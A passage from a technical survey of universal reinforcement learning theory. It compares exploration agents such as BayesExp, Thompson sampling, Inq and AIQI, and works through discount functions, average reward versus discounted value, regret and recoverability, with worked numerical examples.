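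Neither method works if the horizon grows quickly. At age 10,000, an agent with subgeometric weights has a half-weight horizon of about 139 steps, and coin flips produce a given sequence of that length about once in 10^42 attempts. Lattimore and Hutter expected their theorem to extend to horizons below a constant times log t. For coin flips, that constant has to be small. A given sequence of c · log_2 t flips has probability t^(−c), so for c above 1 the expected number of successes over the agent's whole life is finite.

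The policy is also uncomputable, because no program can list all computable environments or find the first one that fits. A computer with a source of random numbers could run the policy for a smaller class that a program can list, such as finite Markov decision processes with deterministic transitions and rational rewards.

### Planned exploration

In 2014 Lattimore and Hutter introduced BayesExp, an agent that replaces the coin flips with planned exploration. It normally follows the Bayes-optimal policy. When it expects to learn enough about its environment by exploring, it spends a whole effective horizon following the plan it expects to learn the most from.

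The measure of learning is information gain, which compares the posterior weights before and after the new percepts. If h′ extends the history h, the gain is

IG(h′ | h) = Σ_ν w_ν(h′) · ln(w_ν(h′)/w_ν(h)).

In the box example with prior weights 0.20, 0.30 and 0.50, a payout on the first press gives a gain of 0.34 and a blank gives 0.16. The payout has probability 0.38, so pressing has an expected gain of 0.23. Waiting has an expected gain of zero.

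The agent can't keep learning at a fixed rate forever. Under its prior, its expected total gain is at most the entropy of the prior, −Σ w_ν · ln w_ν, which is 1.03 for the box. If each exploration is expected to gain at least 0.1, the agent expects to explore at most about ten times. In a particular environment μ, the bound can be up to 1/w_μ times as large.

This explains the condition on the discount. Suppose the agent explores only when the expected gain exceeds δ. By age t it has made at most a constant times 1/δ explorations, each no longer than its current horizon H_t, so they take up at most a constant times

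H_t/(δ · t)

of its life. If the horizon grows more slowly than age, this share goes to zero, even if δ itself falls slowly to zero so that the agent misses nothing in the long run. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, confirm that BayesExp is weakly optimal for stochastic environments under this condition. Quadratic weights violate it.

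Subgeometric weights, γ_t = exp(−√t)/√t, meet this condition as well as Hutter's ratio condition for ergodic Markov decision processes. The ratio of successive weights is

γ_{t+1}/γ_t = exp(√t − √(t+1)) · √(t/(t+1)),

which goes to 1 because √(t+1) − √t is about 1/(2√t). The calculation that gave the half-weight horizon earlier gives, for any ε,

H_t(ε) ≈ 2√t · ln(1/ε) + ln²(1/ε).

This divided by t goes to zero as t grows. (Leike and colleagues leave out the factor 2 in their formula, which doesn't affect the conclusion.) At age 10,000, the ratio is 0.995 and the horizon that covers 99% of the weight is 9.4% of the agent's age. At age one million, the ratio is 0.9995 and the horizon is 0.9% of its age.

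### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling, which dates back to a 1933 paper on clinical trials, explores by drawing an environment ρ at random from the agent's posterior and following the optimal policy for ρ. The agent follows this policy for H_t(ε_t) steps, where ε_t falls to zero, and then draws again.

In the bandit whose unknown arm is good with prior weight 0.01, each draw has a 1% chance of picking the environment with the good arm. When that happens, the agent pulls the arm and learns whether it is good. If the agent drew a new environment every 14 steps, the half-weight horizon for γ = 0.95, it would try the arm after about 1,400 steps on average. The Bayes-optimal agent with the same weights never tries it.

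Leike and colleagues prove that this agent is asymptotically optimal in mean for every countable class of environments, which requires that for every μ in the class

E[V^∗_μ(h_t) − V^π_μ(h_t)] → 0 as t → ∞,

where the expectation covers the histories that π produces in μ. Equivalently, the probability of a shortfall above any fixed size goes to zero. The theorem holds for any summable discount, so it covers quadratic and near-harmonic weights, for which no deterministic policy is even weakly optimal in all deterministic computable environments.

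The two standards allow different mistakes. For example, an agent with quadratic weights might divide its life into blocks, with block k running from step 2^k to step 2^(k+1) − 1. It spends all of block k on a bad action with probability 1/k, independently of the other blocks, and otherwise acts optimally. Around step one million this probability is 1/19, or about 5%, and it keeps falling, so the expected shortfall goes to zero and the agent is optimal in mean. But the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite, so with probability 1 the agent wastes infinitely many blocks. By the time each wasted block ends, it makes up about half of the agent's life so far, and the average shortfall is again well above zero, so the agent is not weakly optimal.

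An agent can also be weakly optimal without being optimal in mean. For example, an agent that makes the same mistake at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, … and nowhere else is weakly optimal under geometric weights, but its expected shortfall at those steps never falls. The block agent needs its random draws because convergence in mean is the same as ordinary convergence when both the policy and the environment are deterministic.

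The proof for Thompson sampling relies on the agent sometimes trying the optimal policy of every environment that still has non-negligible posterior weight. From some step on, nearly all the posterior weight is on a finite set of environments, each with weight at least w_min > 0. For each environment ν in this set, the agent has a chance of at least w_min² of drawing ν twice in a row, and so of following ν's optimal policy for long enough to matter. By then, most of the posterior weight is on environments that make nearly the same predictions about what happens under the agent's own behaviour. These environments must also make nearly the same predictions for each of the optimal policies, because the agent follows each one with high enough probability that a large disagreement would show up in the predictions for its own behaviour.

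Let β be a small number such that the drawn environment ρ and the true environment μ differ by at most 3β in the value they give to either one's optimal policy. Then

V^∗_μ ≤ V^(π∗_μ)_ρ + 3β ≤ V^∗_ρ + 3β ≤ V^(π∗_ρ)_μ + 6β,

where π∗_μ and π∗_ρ are the optimal policies for μ and ρ. The agent follows π∗_ρ, so its shortfall is at most 6β, and β can be as small as one likes if one waits long enough. The argument doesn't limit how fast the horizon may grow.

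Thompson sampling can lose a lot of reward in expectation under the agent's own prior. Leike and colleagues describe a class of n equally likely bandits in which one arm always gives a reward of 1 − ε, another gives 1, and the rest give 0. The position of the best arm differs between bandits. With n = 1,000, ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.95, the Bayes-optimal agent takes the safe arm and loses 10 over 1,000 steps, compared with an agent that knows the best arm. Thompson sampling tries about 500 arms and loses about 500. If the class contains the mixture ξ itself, the designer can avoid most of this loss by giving ξ a prior weight close to 1. The agent then usually draws ξ and follows the Bayes-optimal policy.

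Thompson sampling isn't strongly optimal, even with geometric weights. In one counterexample, a path to a good state might open at some step but never does. The agent has to keep testing the path, and each test takes two steps. After the first step it would do better to turn back, but it continues because it is committed to the environment it sampled. Its shortfall at that moment is at least (γ − γ²)/2, or about 0.024 for γ = 0.95, and this happens infinitely often. Leike expects that drawing a new environment at every step would fix this, given strong assumptions on the discount, but doesn't prove it.

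Cohen and colleagues describe Thompson sampling as weakly optimal in all computable environments. Leike and colleagues, whose proof they cite, leave that question open.

### Inq and strong optimality

Cohen and colleagues designed their Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, or Inq, so that it never commits itself to a long test. For every length m, Inq considers the m-step plan with the largest expected information gain, which they call an expedition. At each step it may start a new expedition or take the next action of one that it could have started up to m − 1 steps earlier. It does this for each expedition with probability

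min{1/(m²(m + 1)), η · G},

where G is the expected gain at the expedition's start and η is a positive constant. With the remaining probability, it takes the Bayes-optimal action. There are m possible starting points for each length m, so the upper limits add up to Σ 1/(m(m + 1)) = 1.

To complete an expedition of m steps, Inq must choose it m times in a row. For m = 3, the probability of choosing it is at most 1/36 at each step, so the chance of choosing it three times in a row is at most 1 in 46,656. For m = 14, the chance is about 1 in 10^48, so this guarantee is as remote in practice as the one for random bursts.

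The proof again relies on the amount to learn being finite. The usual prior based on program length does not guarantee finite entropy, so Cohen and colleagues make the weights fall slightly faster, in proportion to 2^(−K(ν)(1+ε)) for some ε > 0. If Inq chooses an expedition of length m with probability ρ at each step, it completes the expedition with probability at least ρ^m. The expected gain is then at least ρ^m · G, where G is the expected gain from a completed expedition. Since ρ is at most η · G, this is at least ρ^(m+1)/η. The total expected gain over time is finite, so ρ must go to zero, and G goes to zero with it. The mixture ξ therefore predicts the next m steps correctly in the long run, under any policy the agent might follow.

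Under a bounded horizon, there is a fixed m such that the next m steps carry all but a small share of the remaining discount weight at every age. The Bayes-optimal plan is then nearly optimal in the true environment too, and Inq follows it for m steps with probability approaching 1. Inq is therefore strongly optimal in all computable environments, including random ones.

The 2011 impossibility theorem covers only deterministic policies. Inq avoids this result because, at every step of a test, it will most likely return to the better action.

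The proof needs a bounded horizon, so it covers geometric weights but not subgeometric or power weights. For each fixed m, the prediction errors for the next m steps go to zero, but an agent with a growing horizon has to predict more and more steps at once. Cohen and colleagues suspect that Inq fails in that case. They also suspect, more tentatively, that no agent with an unbounded horizon can be strongly optimal in all computable environments.

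Hutter's guarantee for ergodic Markov decision processes favours the opposite design choice, because a self-optimising policy for them needs a growing horizon. The two results don't conflict. With γ = 0.95, Inq eventually tries an untested arm and does well on its own history, but it would lose value if it took over late from an agent that had never tried the arm.

Cohen and colleagues also compared simplified versions of Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling on grids where one cell gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. On 10-by-10 grids the three did about equally well. On 20-by-20 grids Thompson sampling did worse than the other two, probably because it acted at random whenever the reward location it sampled was too far away to plan for. The agents had γ = 0.99 but planned only six steps ahead, which covers about 6% of the remaining discount weight. The experiment therefore shows the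 benefit of visiting new cells but doesn't test the theory of horizons.

### Optimistic agents

An agent can also explore by optimism. Among the environments it still considers possible, it picks the one where it could earn the most reward and acts optimally for it. In the bandit, it pulls the unknown arm at step 1, however small the prior weight it gives to that arm being good. Leike and colleagues cite 2015 work by Peter Sunehag and Hutter as showing that optimism can also lead to asymptotic optimality.

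Suppose the class contains finitely many environments, all deterministic, and the agent keeps its chosen environment until a percept contradicts it. With ten environments, this happens at most nine times, because no percept contradicts the true one. After the last contradiction, the agent receives exactly the rewards its chosen environment predicts. Their value is at least the best achievable in the true environment, because the true environment was among the options, so the agent is now optimal under any summable discount. The argument fails for an infinite class because the agent may keep choosing environments that are later contradicted.

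### Agents that predict their own returns

The agents so far plan ahead in a model of the environment. Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues presented in 2023, also has a model of its own behaviour. It assumes that its future behaviour will follow this second model and takes the action with the highest value under that assumption, so it doesn't have to search for an optimal plan. In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) report that the 2023 proof of asymptotic optimality relies on unjustified assumptions, a criticism they credit to Cole Wyeth.

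Kim and Lee repair the result by having Self-AIXI take a random action with a small constant probability τ. They assume that the agent's class of environments contains the true environment and that its class of policies contains the agent's own policy. Under geometric weights, the modified agent is then strongly optimal up to a tolerance ε, meaning that its shortfall eventually stays below ε. The designer can make ε as small as desired by reducing τ.

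Their own agent, AIQI, has no model of the environment. It predicts the discounted sum of its next H rewards for each available action and takes the action with the highest prediction, except that it again acts at random with probability τ. It learns the correct sum for a step only H steps later, so it rotates among N separate predictors. Each predictor handles every N-th step and has complete data for the steps it handled before.

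AIQI is also strongly optimal up to ε. For γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.1, the theorem requires random actions at most once in 2,000 time steps on average, and predictions in increments of 1/2,000. Each prediction must cover 149 rewards, with 226 predictors in rotation. Single random actions are enough because their rate never falls and the horizon is bounded, so every run of actions of a fixed length keeps recurring. The constant rate also means that the agent never stops making random mistakes.

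The main assumption is a "grain of truth", meaning that the class of predictors includes one that gives the correct probabilities for the agent's future rewards. This is hard to satisfy because those probabilities depend on the agent's behaviour, which depends on the predictors. Kim and Lee point to a known solution that uses reflective oracles, hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs which may consult the same device. The theorem therefore describes an ideal agent, although they also test a computable approximation.

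The main proof uses geometric weights. The appendix extends it to discounts for which γ_{t+1}/γ_t eventually stays below some number less than 1, so the horizon is again bounded. Subgeometric, power and near-harmonic weights all fail this condition.

AIQI isn't self-optimising, even up to ε. In Kim and Lee's counterexample, the agent takes over from a policy that acts in rounds of H steps. A round gives a reward of 1 if every action in it is action 1, 0 if the agent starts with action 1 and later deviates, and a small reward otherwise. The old policy rarely completed a round of 1s, so starting with action 1 has a low return in the data. AIQI predicts returns from these data, so it avoids starting with action 1 even though it could complete the round itself. A Bayes-optimal agent that knew this environment would plan the full round of 1s.

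Kim and Lee also prove that any policy that is strongly optimal up to ε in every environment of the class eventually comes within ε of the best value in the mixture ξ, along its own history. Exploring more than is optimal under the prior can therefore lower the agent's value in ξ early on, but in the long run the loss is at most ε.

### The objection from dangerous exploration

An agent that has to test everything will also test things that can destroy it. In the example of the room with the one-way door, the door leads to a garden in one environment and a pit in the other. An agent that is weakly optimal in both has to leave the room with probability 1 if the door leads to the garden. Until it leaves, it sees the same percepts in either case, so it also leaves with probability 1 if the door leads to the pit. The same follows for strong optimality and optimality in mean. A prior weight of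 0.999 on the pit may delay the agent's exit, but can't prevent it.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* turns this into a general objection. Given an assumption about the true environment, an agent that is asymptotically optimal in all computable environments is eventually destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1. Cohen, Catt and Hutter wrote this paper a year after presenting Inq, and the objection also applies to Inq.

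One reply is that nothing better is possible without further assumptions. In the Inq paper, Cohen and colleagues argue that no learner can guarantee a bounded loss when there are many different traps, but that we can still ask it to make the best of its situation. This defends asymptotic optimality as a standard, but it is not a reason to build an agent that walks into the pit. The Bayes-optimal agent that gives the pit a weight of 0.999 stays in the room, which seems the better choice if the prior is at all reasonable.

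Leike and colleagues concede that their agent has to explore every trap in case it hides a treasure. They would prefer finite-time guarantees but think these are probably impossible in such a general setting. For some results, they assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes. That assumption answers the objection, but the designer then has to know that the environment contains no traps. The 2020 paper suggests a more cautious approach, in which the agent leaves exploration to a mentor and aims only to do about as well as the mentor.

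The next table lists the discount condition for each guarantee. None of the guarantees protects the agent from traps.

| Agent | Class of environments | Discount condition | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random bursts | all deterministic computable | geometric | weak optimality |
| BayesExp | countable, may be random | horizon grows more slowly than age, as with geometric and subgeometric weights | weak optimality |
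| Thompson sampling | countable, may be random | any summable discount | optimality in mean |
| Inq | all computable, may be random | bounded horizon, as with geometric weights | strong optimality |
| Optimistic agent | finite, deterministic | any summable discount | strong optimality |
| Self-AIXI with random actions | countable, with the agent's own policy in its policy class | geometric | strong optimality up to ε |
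| AIQI | any for which the predictors have a grain of truth | γ_{t+1}/γ_t eventually below a number less than 1 | strong optimality up to ε |

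## How discounted value relates to average reward and regret

Someone who runs an agent for a million steps may judge it by the total reward it collected, or equivalently by its average reward per step, and not by the discounted value that it maximised. For a sequence of rewards r_1, r_2, …, the average up to step m is

U_m = (r_1 + … + r_m)/m,

and the discounted value of the same rewards from step t on is, as before,

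V_t = (γ_t r_t + γ_{t+1} r_{t+1} + …)/Γ_t.

The average reward U_m covers the agent's rewards up to time m, while the discounted value V_t covers its rewards from time t onward. The long-run average reward is the limit of U_m as m grows, and the limiting discounted value is the limit of V_t as t grows. Either limit may fail to exist.

Hutter compared average reward with discounted value in 2006. He assumed only that the rewards lie in [0,1] and that the discount weights are summable and never increase, so his results hold for any environment. If both limits exist, they are equal. If the quasi-horizon Γ_t/γ_t grows at least in proportion to t and the average reward has a limit, the discounted value has the same limit. If the quasi-horizon grows at most in proportion to t and the discounted value has a limit, the average reward has the same limit.

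Near-harmonic weights meet only the first growth condition, while geometric and subgeometric weights meet only the second. Power weights meet both, so under a power discount, average reward has a limit exactly when discounted value does.

### Value as a mixture of averages

To prove that the average determines the value, let δ_j = γ_j − γ_{j+1} be the drop in weight after step j. No drop is negative, and each weight γ_i is the sum of the drops from step i on. Replacing the weights by these sums and regrouping gives

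V_t = (1/Γ_t) · Σ_{j≥t} δ_j · (r_t + … + r_j) = (1/Γ_t) · Σ_{j≥t} δ_j · [j·U_j − (t − 1)·U_{t−1}].

The value is therefore a weighted mixture of averages, minus a correction for the rewards before step t. The drops from step t on add up to γ_t, and the products j·δ_j add up to (t − 1)γ_t + Γ_t. If every average equalled α, the value would be exactly α. If the averages from step t − 1 on are all within ε of α, the value is within

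(1 + 2(t − 1)γ_t/Γ_t) · ε

of α. Under quadratic weights, the factor in front of ε is below 3 at every age, so the value converges whenever the average does. Under geometric weights with γ = 0.95, it is about 1,000 at age 10,000 and keeps growing.

Hutter proves the converse by writing an average as a mixture of discounted values. For quadratic weights this takes two lines. The definition of V_t gives r_t = (t + 1)V_t − t·V_{t+1}, and adding these equations up to step m gives

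U_m = 2 · (V_1 + … + V_m)/m − V_{m+1}.

If V_t converges to α, the right-hand side converges to 2α − α = α. Other weights give a similar formula whose last term has the coefficient Γ_{m+1}/(m·γ_m). This coefficient stays bounded if the quasi-horizon grows at most in proportion to age.

Proving that the two limits are equal takes one more step, because a discount can alternate between geometric and near-harmonic stretches and meet neither growth condition. The quasi-horizon of such a discount exceeds the agent's age infinitely often. At those ages the factor multiplying ε is below 3, so the discounted value comes arbitrarily close to the limit of the average. If the discounted value has a limit, that limit must therefore equal the limit of the average.

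### Rewards for which only one limit exists

Alternating rewards 1, 0, 1, 0, … have an average of 1/2. Under geometric weights, the value at a step with reward 1 is

(1 − γ)(1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …) = 1/(1 + γ),

and at a step with reward 0 it is γ/(1 + γ). With γ = 0.95 the value alternates between 0.513 and 0.487 for ever.

Longer runs make the difference larger. Suppose the agent receives one 1, two 0s, three 1s, four 0s, and so on. The average still converges to 1/2, because the runs lengthen more slowly than the agent ages. But a run at age 10,000 lasts about 141 steps, and a geometric agent with γ = 0.95 has over 99.9% of its remaining weight on the next 141 steps. Its value is therefore close to 1 at the start of a run of 1s and close to 0 at the start of a run of 0s.

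If each run is twice as long as the one before (1, 00, 1111, …), the average reward doesn't converge. It falls to 1/3 by the end of each run of 0s and rises to about 2/3 by the end of each run of 1s. Under near-harmonic weights, the run that starts at step 2^n has a total weight of about 1/(n(n + 1) ln 2). Successive runs therefore have nearly equal weights, and the discounted value slowly converges to 1/2. Around step one million, it still moves between about 0.51 and 0.49.

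In the next table, a single number is a limit, and a range means that the quantity keeps moving between the two ends.

| Rewards | Average reward | Geometric, γ = 0.95 | Subgeometric | Quadratic | Near-harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 1, 0, … | 1/2 | 0.487 to 0.513 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Runs of 1, 2, 3, 4, … steps | 1/2 | 0 to 1 | 0.33 to 0.67 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Runs of 1, 2, 4, 8, … steps | 1/3 to 2/3 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 1/3 to 2/3 | 1/2 |

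The subgeometric column shows that a growing horizon isn't enough. The horizon has to grow at least in proportion to the agent's age. Hutter proves that whenever a non-increasing discount violates one of the growth conditions, the corresponding result fails for some sequence of rewards. For γ = 0.95, one such sequence has fourteen 1s starting at each of the steps 32, 64, 128, … and 0s everywhere else. Its average goes to zero, but its discounted value is above 0.5 at the start of every run of 1s.

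The assumption that the weights never increase is also necessary. If the odd steps have weight zero, the rewards 1, 0, 1, 0, … have a discounted value of 0 at every step and an average of 1/2. Even weights that change smoothly can break the equality. Hutter takes γ_t = (2 + cos(π√(2t)))/t², whose successive ratios go to 1, and combines it with the runs of 1, 2, 3, 4, … steps. The waves in the weights keep pace with the runs and always favour the 0s, so the value converges to about 0.34 while the average converges to 1/2. (The paper gives the limit as 1/2 − 1/π, or 0.18. This can't be right, because the factor in brackets never leaves the range from 1 to 3, so the 1s keep at least a quarter of the weight. The correct limit is 1/2 − 1/(2π).)

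### Good by one measure, poor by the other

Hutter's results compare the discounted value and the average of the same rewards, but they don't imply that the policy with the highest discounted value also has the highest average. Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) illustrate this in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* with an agent that repeatedly chooses between two routes. With their rewards halved to fit [0,1], the left route gives a reward of 0.5 at once and the right route gives 1 on the fifth step. If both routes return the agent to its starting point after five steps, going left averages 0.1 per step and going right averages 0.2.

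A geometric agent prefers the right route only if γ⁴ > 1/2, which means γ > 0.841. With γ = 0.8 it goes left forever. If both routes take 100 steps and the reward on the right still comes at the end, the agent needs γ > 0.993 to go right, and for 1,000 steps it needs γ > 0.9993. A quadratic agent goes left at steps 1 and 6 and right from step 11 on. It eventually takes the better route however long the routes are, because the ratio between the weights of two steps a fixed distance apart goes to 1.

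Regret measures this kind of loss. The regret of a policy π in environment μ after m steps is

R_m(π, μ) = max_{π′} E[r_1 + … + r_m | π′] − E[r_1 + … + r_m | π],

where the maximum is over all policies and both expectations are in μ. Regret uses no discount. It is sublinear if R_m/m goes to zero, which means that the agent's expected average reward catches up with the best possible one. In the five-step example, the agent with γ = 0.8 has a regret of 0.1 per step, whereas the quadratic agent loses a total of 1.

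The competing policy π′ acts optimally from step 1, so regret includes the reward a policy keeps losing because of early mistakes, which the definition of self-optimising does not count. Leike points out that this makes the standard unattainable without further assumptions. In the one-way door example, any policy's regrets in the two environments add up to m/2.

### Recoverability

Leike and colleagues therefore assume that mistakes can be made good in time. An environment μ is recoverable in their sense if

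max_π |E[V^∗_μ(h_t) | π^∗_μ] − E[V^∗_μ(h_t) | π]| → 0 as t → ∞,

where π^∗_μ is the optimal policy for μ. Both terms measure the best value that an agent could still obtain from step t on. In the first, the agent has acted optimally until then, and in the second it has followed π, which may be the worst policy available.

Ryabko and Hutter's condition of the same name is about average reward, but this one depends on the discount. Suppose a bad policy can leave the agent ten steps away from the place where it earns its reward, and it earns nothing on the way back. Under geometric weights, the return takes up the same share of the remaining weight at every age (40% with γ = 0.95), as an experiment of fixed length does. If the horizon grows with age, that share shrinks.

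If the effective horizon grows without limit, every weakly communicating decision process with finitely many states is recoverable, including those with hidden states. "Weakly communicating" means the agent can reach any state from any other, except states it leaves for good whatever it does. Under geometric weights these processes are generally not recoverable, because the environment would have to let the agent recover faster and faster as it ages.

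### From discounted value to sublinear regret

Leike and colleagues assume that the discount weights are all positive and never increase, and that the effective horizon H_t(ε) grows more slowly than t for every ε above 0. They prove that if the environment is also recoverable, every policy that is asymptotically optimal in mean has sublinear regret.

For the proof, fix m and let π′ be a policy that collects the most reward in the first m steps. Let d_k be the expected reward of π′ at step k minus that of π, so that the regret is d_1 + … + d_m. From any step t on, π′ can obtain at most the best value available from its own histories. By recoverability, this is close to the best value available from the histories of π, and since π is optimal in mean, it nearly attains that value. So for every ε there is a step t_0, the same for all m, such that

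D_t = (1/Γ_t) · (γ_t d_t + γ_{t+1} d_{t+1} + …) < ε for all t ≥ t_0.

It remains to turn these discounted sums into a plain sum, as in Hutter's converse. The differences after step m don't belong to the regret, but they affect D_t. Bounding each of them by −1 gives

R_m ≤ t_0 + ε(m − t_0 + 1) + (1 + ε)/(1 − ε) · H_m(ε).

After division by m, the first term goes to zero and the second is at most about ε. The third goes to zero if the horizon grows more slowly than age. With subgeometric weights and ε = 0.01, the third term is 9.6% at m = 10,000 and 0.9% at m = 1,000,000. The theorem gives no rate of convergence because t_0 depends on how fast the agent learns.

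The optimal policy for μ maximises discounted reward, but it is trivially optimal in mean, so under the same assumptions it also has sublinear regret. The agent that goes left for ever with γ = 0.8 isn't a counterexample, because its environment isn't recoverable under that discount, since an agent halfway along the right route always has a higher value than one halfway along the left.

The converse of the theorem is false. The agent described earlier that errs only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, … makes just 20 mistakes in its first million steps, but it isn't optimal in mean under geometric weights.

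### Where quadratic weights fall

Quadratic weights violate the third assumption, because their horizon H_t(ε) = t(1/ε − 1) is proportional to age. With ε = 0.01, the last term of the bound is about 101·m, although regret can't exceed m. Leike and colleagues say that the theorem can fail for such horizons, since the policy might infinitely often spend a constant fraction of its horizon exploring. But it would lose a constant share of its value each time, and the probability that a policy optimal in mean does this goes to zero. Its expected loss, as a fraction of its lifetime, therefore also goes to zero.

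A small change to the proof shows that the conclusion does hold for quadratic weights. The regret doesn't depend on what π′ does after step m, so let it follow the optimal policy for μ from then on. By recoverability, its value at step m + 1 is then at least that of π, up to ε, so D_{m+1} is above −ε as well as below ε. The identity behind Hutter's converse now gives

d_{t_0} + … + d_m = (t_0 + 1)·D_{t_0} + 2·(D_{t_0+1} + … + D_m) − m·D_{m+1} ≤ 3εm.

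So the regret is at most t_0 + 3εm, where ε can be arbitrarily small. The same argument works for every discount whose quasi-horizon grows at most in proportion to age, including all power discounts. With quadratic weights, Thompson sampling therefore has sublinear regret in every recoverable environment of its class. The Bayes-optimal agent for a countable class of ergodic Markov decision processes does too, because it is self-optimising by Hutter's 2002 theorem.

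With near-harmonic weights, by contrast, an agent can be strongly optimal and still have large regret. Suppose one arm of a bandit always gives reward 0 and the other always gives 1. For each n = 1, 2, 3, …, the agent pulls the bad arm from step 2^(2^n) until its age has doubled, and it pulls the good arm at all other times. The bad run carries 3% of the weight that remains at its start for n = 5, and 0.1% for n = 10. This share goes to zero, so the agent's shortfall does too, which makes the agent strongly optimal. But when a bad run ends at step m, the agent has spent at least half its steps on the bad arm, so its regret is at least m/2.

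### Whether average reward should replace discounting

In continuing tasks, which don't divide into separate episodes, some researchers want to drop discounting altogether. Naik and colleagues point out that large problems need function approximation, where the agent can represent only some of the possible policies. For a fixed γ, a policy is usually defined as optimal if it has the highest discounted value in every state. A table with an action for every state can always represent such a policy, but a limited representation often can't. One representable policy may then have a higher value in some states and another in others, and the definition doesn't rank them.

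To rank them, the designer can average the values over states, but has to choose how much each state counts. Using the starting states would favour the beginning of a life that has no end. Naik and colleagues find it more natural to weight each state by the share of time d_π(s) that the policy π spends there. For the undivided value v(s), which counts a reward j steps ahead with weight γ^j, they obtain

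(1 − γ) · Σ_s d_π(s) · v(s) = long-run average reward of π,

for every γ below 1. If the first state has the distribution d_π, every later state has it too, so the expected reward is the same at each step and the discount cancels. This holds for any summable weights that don't depend on the state. The choice of γ then makes no difference to the ranking.

Many algorithms still behave differently for different γ, because they pick the action with the highest discounted value in each state, as in the example with two routes. In a finite Markov decision process, some policy is optimal for all γ above a critical value and also maximises average reward. But the critical value depends on the environment, which the agent doesn't know, and most learning algorithms become less stable as γ approaches 1.

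In an example from *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026), an agent on a row of cells can walk to a goal in five steps that cost 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, with no further cost after that, or stay where it is at a cost of 1 per step. With a discount factor of 0.9, walking costs 11.4 in total and staying forever costs 10, so the agent never reaches the goal. *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) observes that most leading algorithms train on discounted reward although researchers judge them by total or average reward, and calls the discounted objective a "crutch".

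As in the bandit, discounting can be defended on the grounds that the discount may be part of what the designer wants. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) treats it that way. *On the Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Transition Look-Ahead* (2025) illustrates this with a construction in which the environment resets to its start with probability 1 − γ after every step. The long-run average reward of a policy that depends only on the state then equals 1 − γ times its discounted value without the resets. An agent with γ = 0.95 thus acts as if it restarted every 20 steps on average.

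Discounting also has practical advantages. With a discount, each round of the standard update multiplies the error in the estimated values by at most γ. *Bridging the Gap Between Average and Discounted TD Learning* (2026) explains that the average-reward update has no such guarantee and that its theory is less complete. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists many open statistical questions about average reward. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that in deep reinforcement learning, a lower γ usually makes performance more stable, even when the true objective has no discount.

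Much recent work treats average reward as the goal and γ as a setting of the algorithm. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) evaluates agents by average reward but trains them with discounted algorithms, on the grounds that researchers understand these better and that a γ close to 1 is good enough. *A Computationally Efficient Algorithm for Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Linear MDPs* (2025) solves the average-reward problem through a discounted one with a carefully chosen γ. A state's unnormalised discounted value is roughly the average reward divided by 1 − γ, plus a term that depends on the state. When γ is large, the first part can dwarf the differences that matter for choosing actions. For example, with an average reward of 0.5 and γ = 0.999, it is 500 in every state. *Reward Centering* (2024) removes this constant by subtracting the average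 reward from all rewards.

The case for average reward is strong when the designer wants good performance over a long life, the agent can recover from its mistakes, and the alternative is a fixed γ taken from habit. It is weaker in the general environments of this theory. Hutter points out that the real world is neither ergodic nor fully observable, and in such environments the long-run average may not exist. Even when it exists, no finite stretch of bad behaviour affects it, so an agent can waste its first million steps without penalty. For finite Markov decision processes, a second criterion called bias fixes this problem. *Bellman Residual Bracketing* (2026) defines the optimal bias as the limit, as γ goes to 1, of the optimal undivided value minus g/(1 − γ), where g is the best average reward. A policy is bias-optimal if the gap between its undivided value and the optimal one goes to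 0 in the same limit. A policy that wastes a million steps doesn't meet this condition.

Naik and colleagues' objection about ranking applies to any agent with a limited representation, even with quadratic weights, but not to the Bayes-optimal agent, which can choose among all policies. An agent with a limited representation could rank its policies by their value at step 1, but quadratic weights would then give half of the total weight to the first reward.

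## Computing and simulating agents with general discounts

A program can add up only finitely many rewards, so it has to cut off the discounted sum. The effective horizon H_t(ε) gives the number of steps to include for a given error.

### Cutting the sum at the horizon

Let n = H_t(ε), and let W^π_μ(h_t) be the value of policy π when only the next n rewards count, still divided by Γ_t. Rewards lie in [0,1], so the missing part is at least 0 and at most Γ_{t+n}/Γ_t, which is at most ε by the definition of the horizon. For every policy π, therefore,

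W^π_μ(h_t) ≤ V^π_μ(h_t) ≤ W^π_μ(h_t) + ε.

Now let σ be the policy with the highest truncated value, and let π^∗ be the optimal one. Leaving out the history, we have

V^∗_μ ≤ W^(π^∗)_μ + ε ≤ W^σ_μ + ε ≤ V^σ_μ + ε.

An agent that follows σ therefore loses at most ε. The bound is ε rather than 2ε because truncating the sum never raises a value. The same proof works for the mixture ξ.

For ε = 0.05, the earlier horizon formulas give a depth of 59 steps under γ = 0.95 and 19t steps under quadratic weights. The last column of the table gives the number of action sequences of that length when there are two actions.

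| Weights | Age | Search depth for ε = 0.05 | Action sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric, γ = 0.95 | any | 59 | about 6 · 10^17 |
| Quadratic | 10 | 190 | about 10^57 |
| Quadratic | 100 | 1,900 | about 10^572 |

The bound applies to an agent that searches once and then carries out its plan. If the agent searches again at every step, the end point moves, as it does for a moving window, and the losses can add up. Each new choice may lose up to ε, and the value at step t weights a loss at step k by Γ_k/Γ_t. For γ = 0.95 these weights sum to 20, so a tolerance of 0.05 gives no guarantee. A tolerance of 0.0025 reduces the total to 0.05, but requires a search depth of 117 steps. For quadratic weights the factors are t/k, whose sum is infinite, so no constant tolerance gives a guarantee.

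A fixed end date avoids the problem. If the weights equal γ_t up to some step m and 0 afterwards, they depend only on the date, so the discount is time-consistent and replanning adds no further loss. With quadratic weights, an agent that will run for T steps can set the end date at step 20T. At every age up to T, less than 5% of the remaining weight then lies beyond that date.

### What a growing horizon costs

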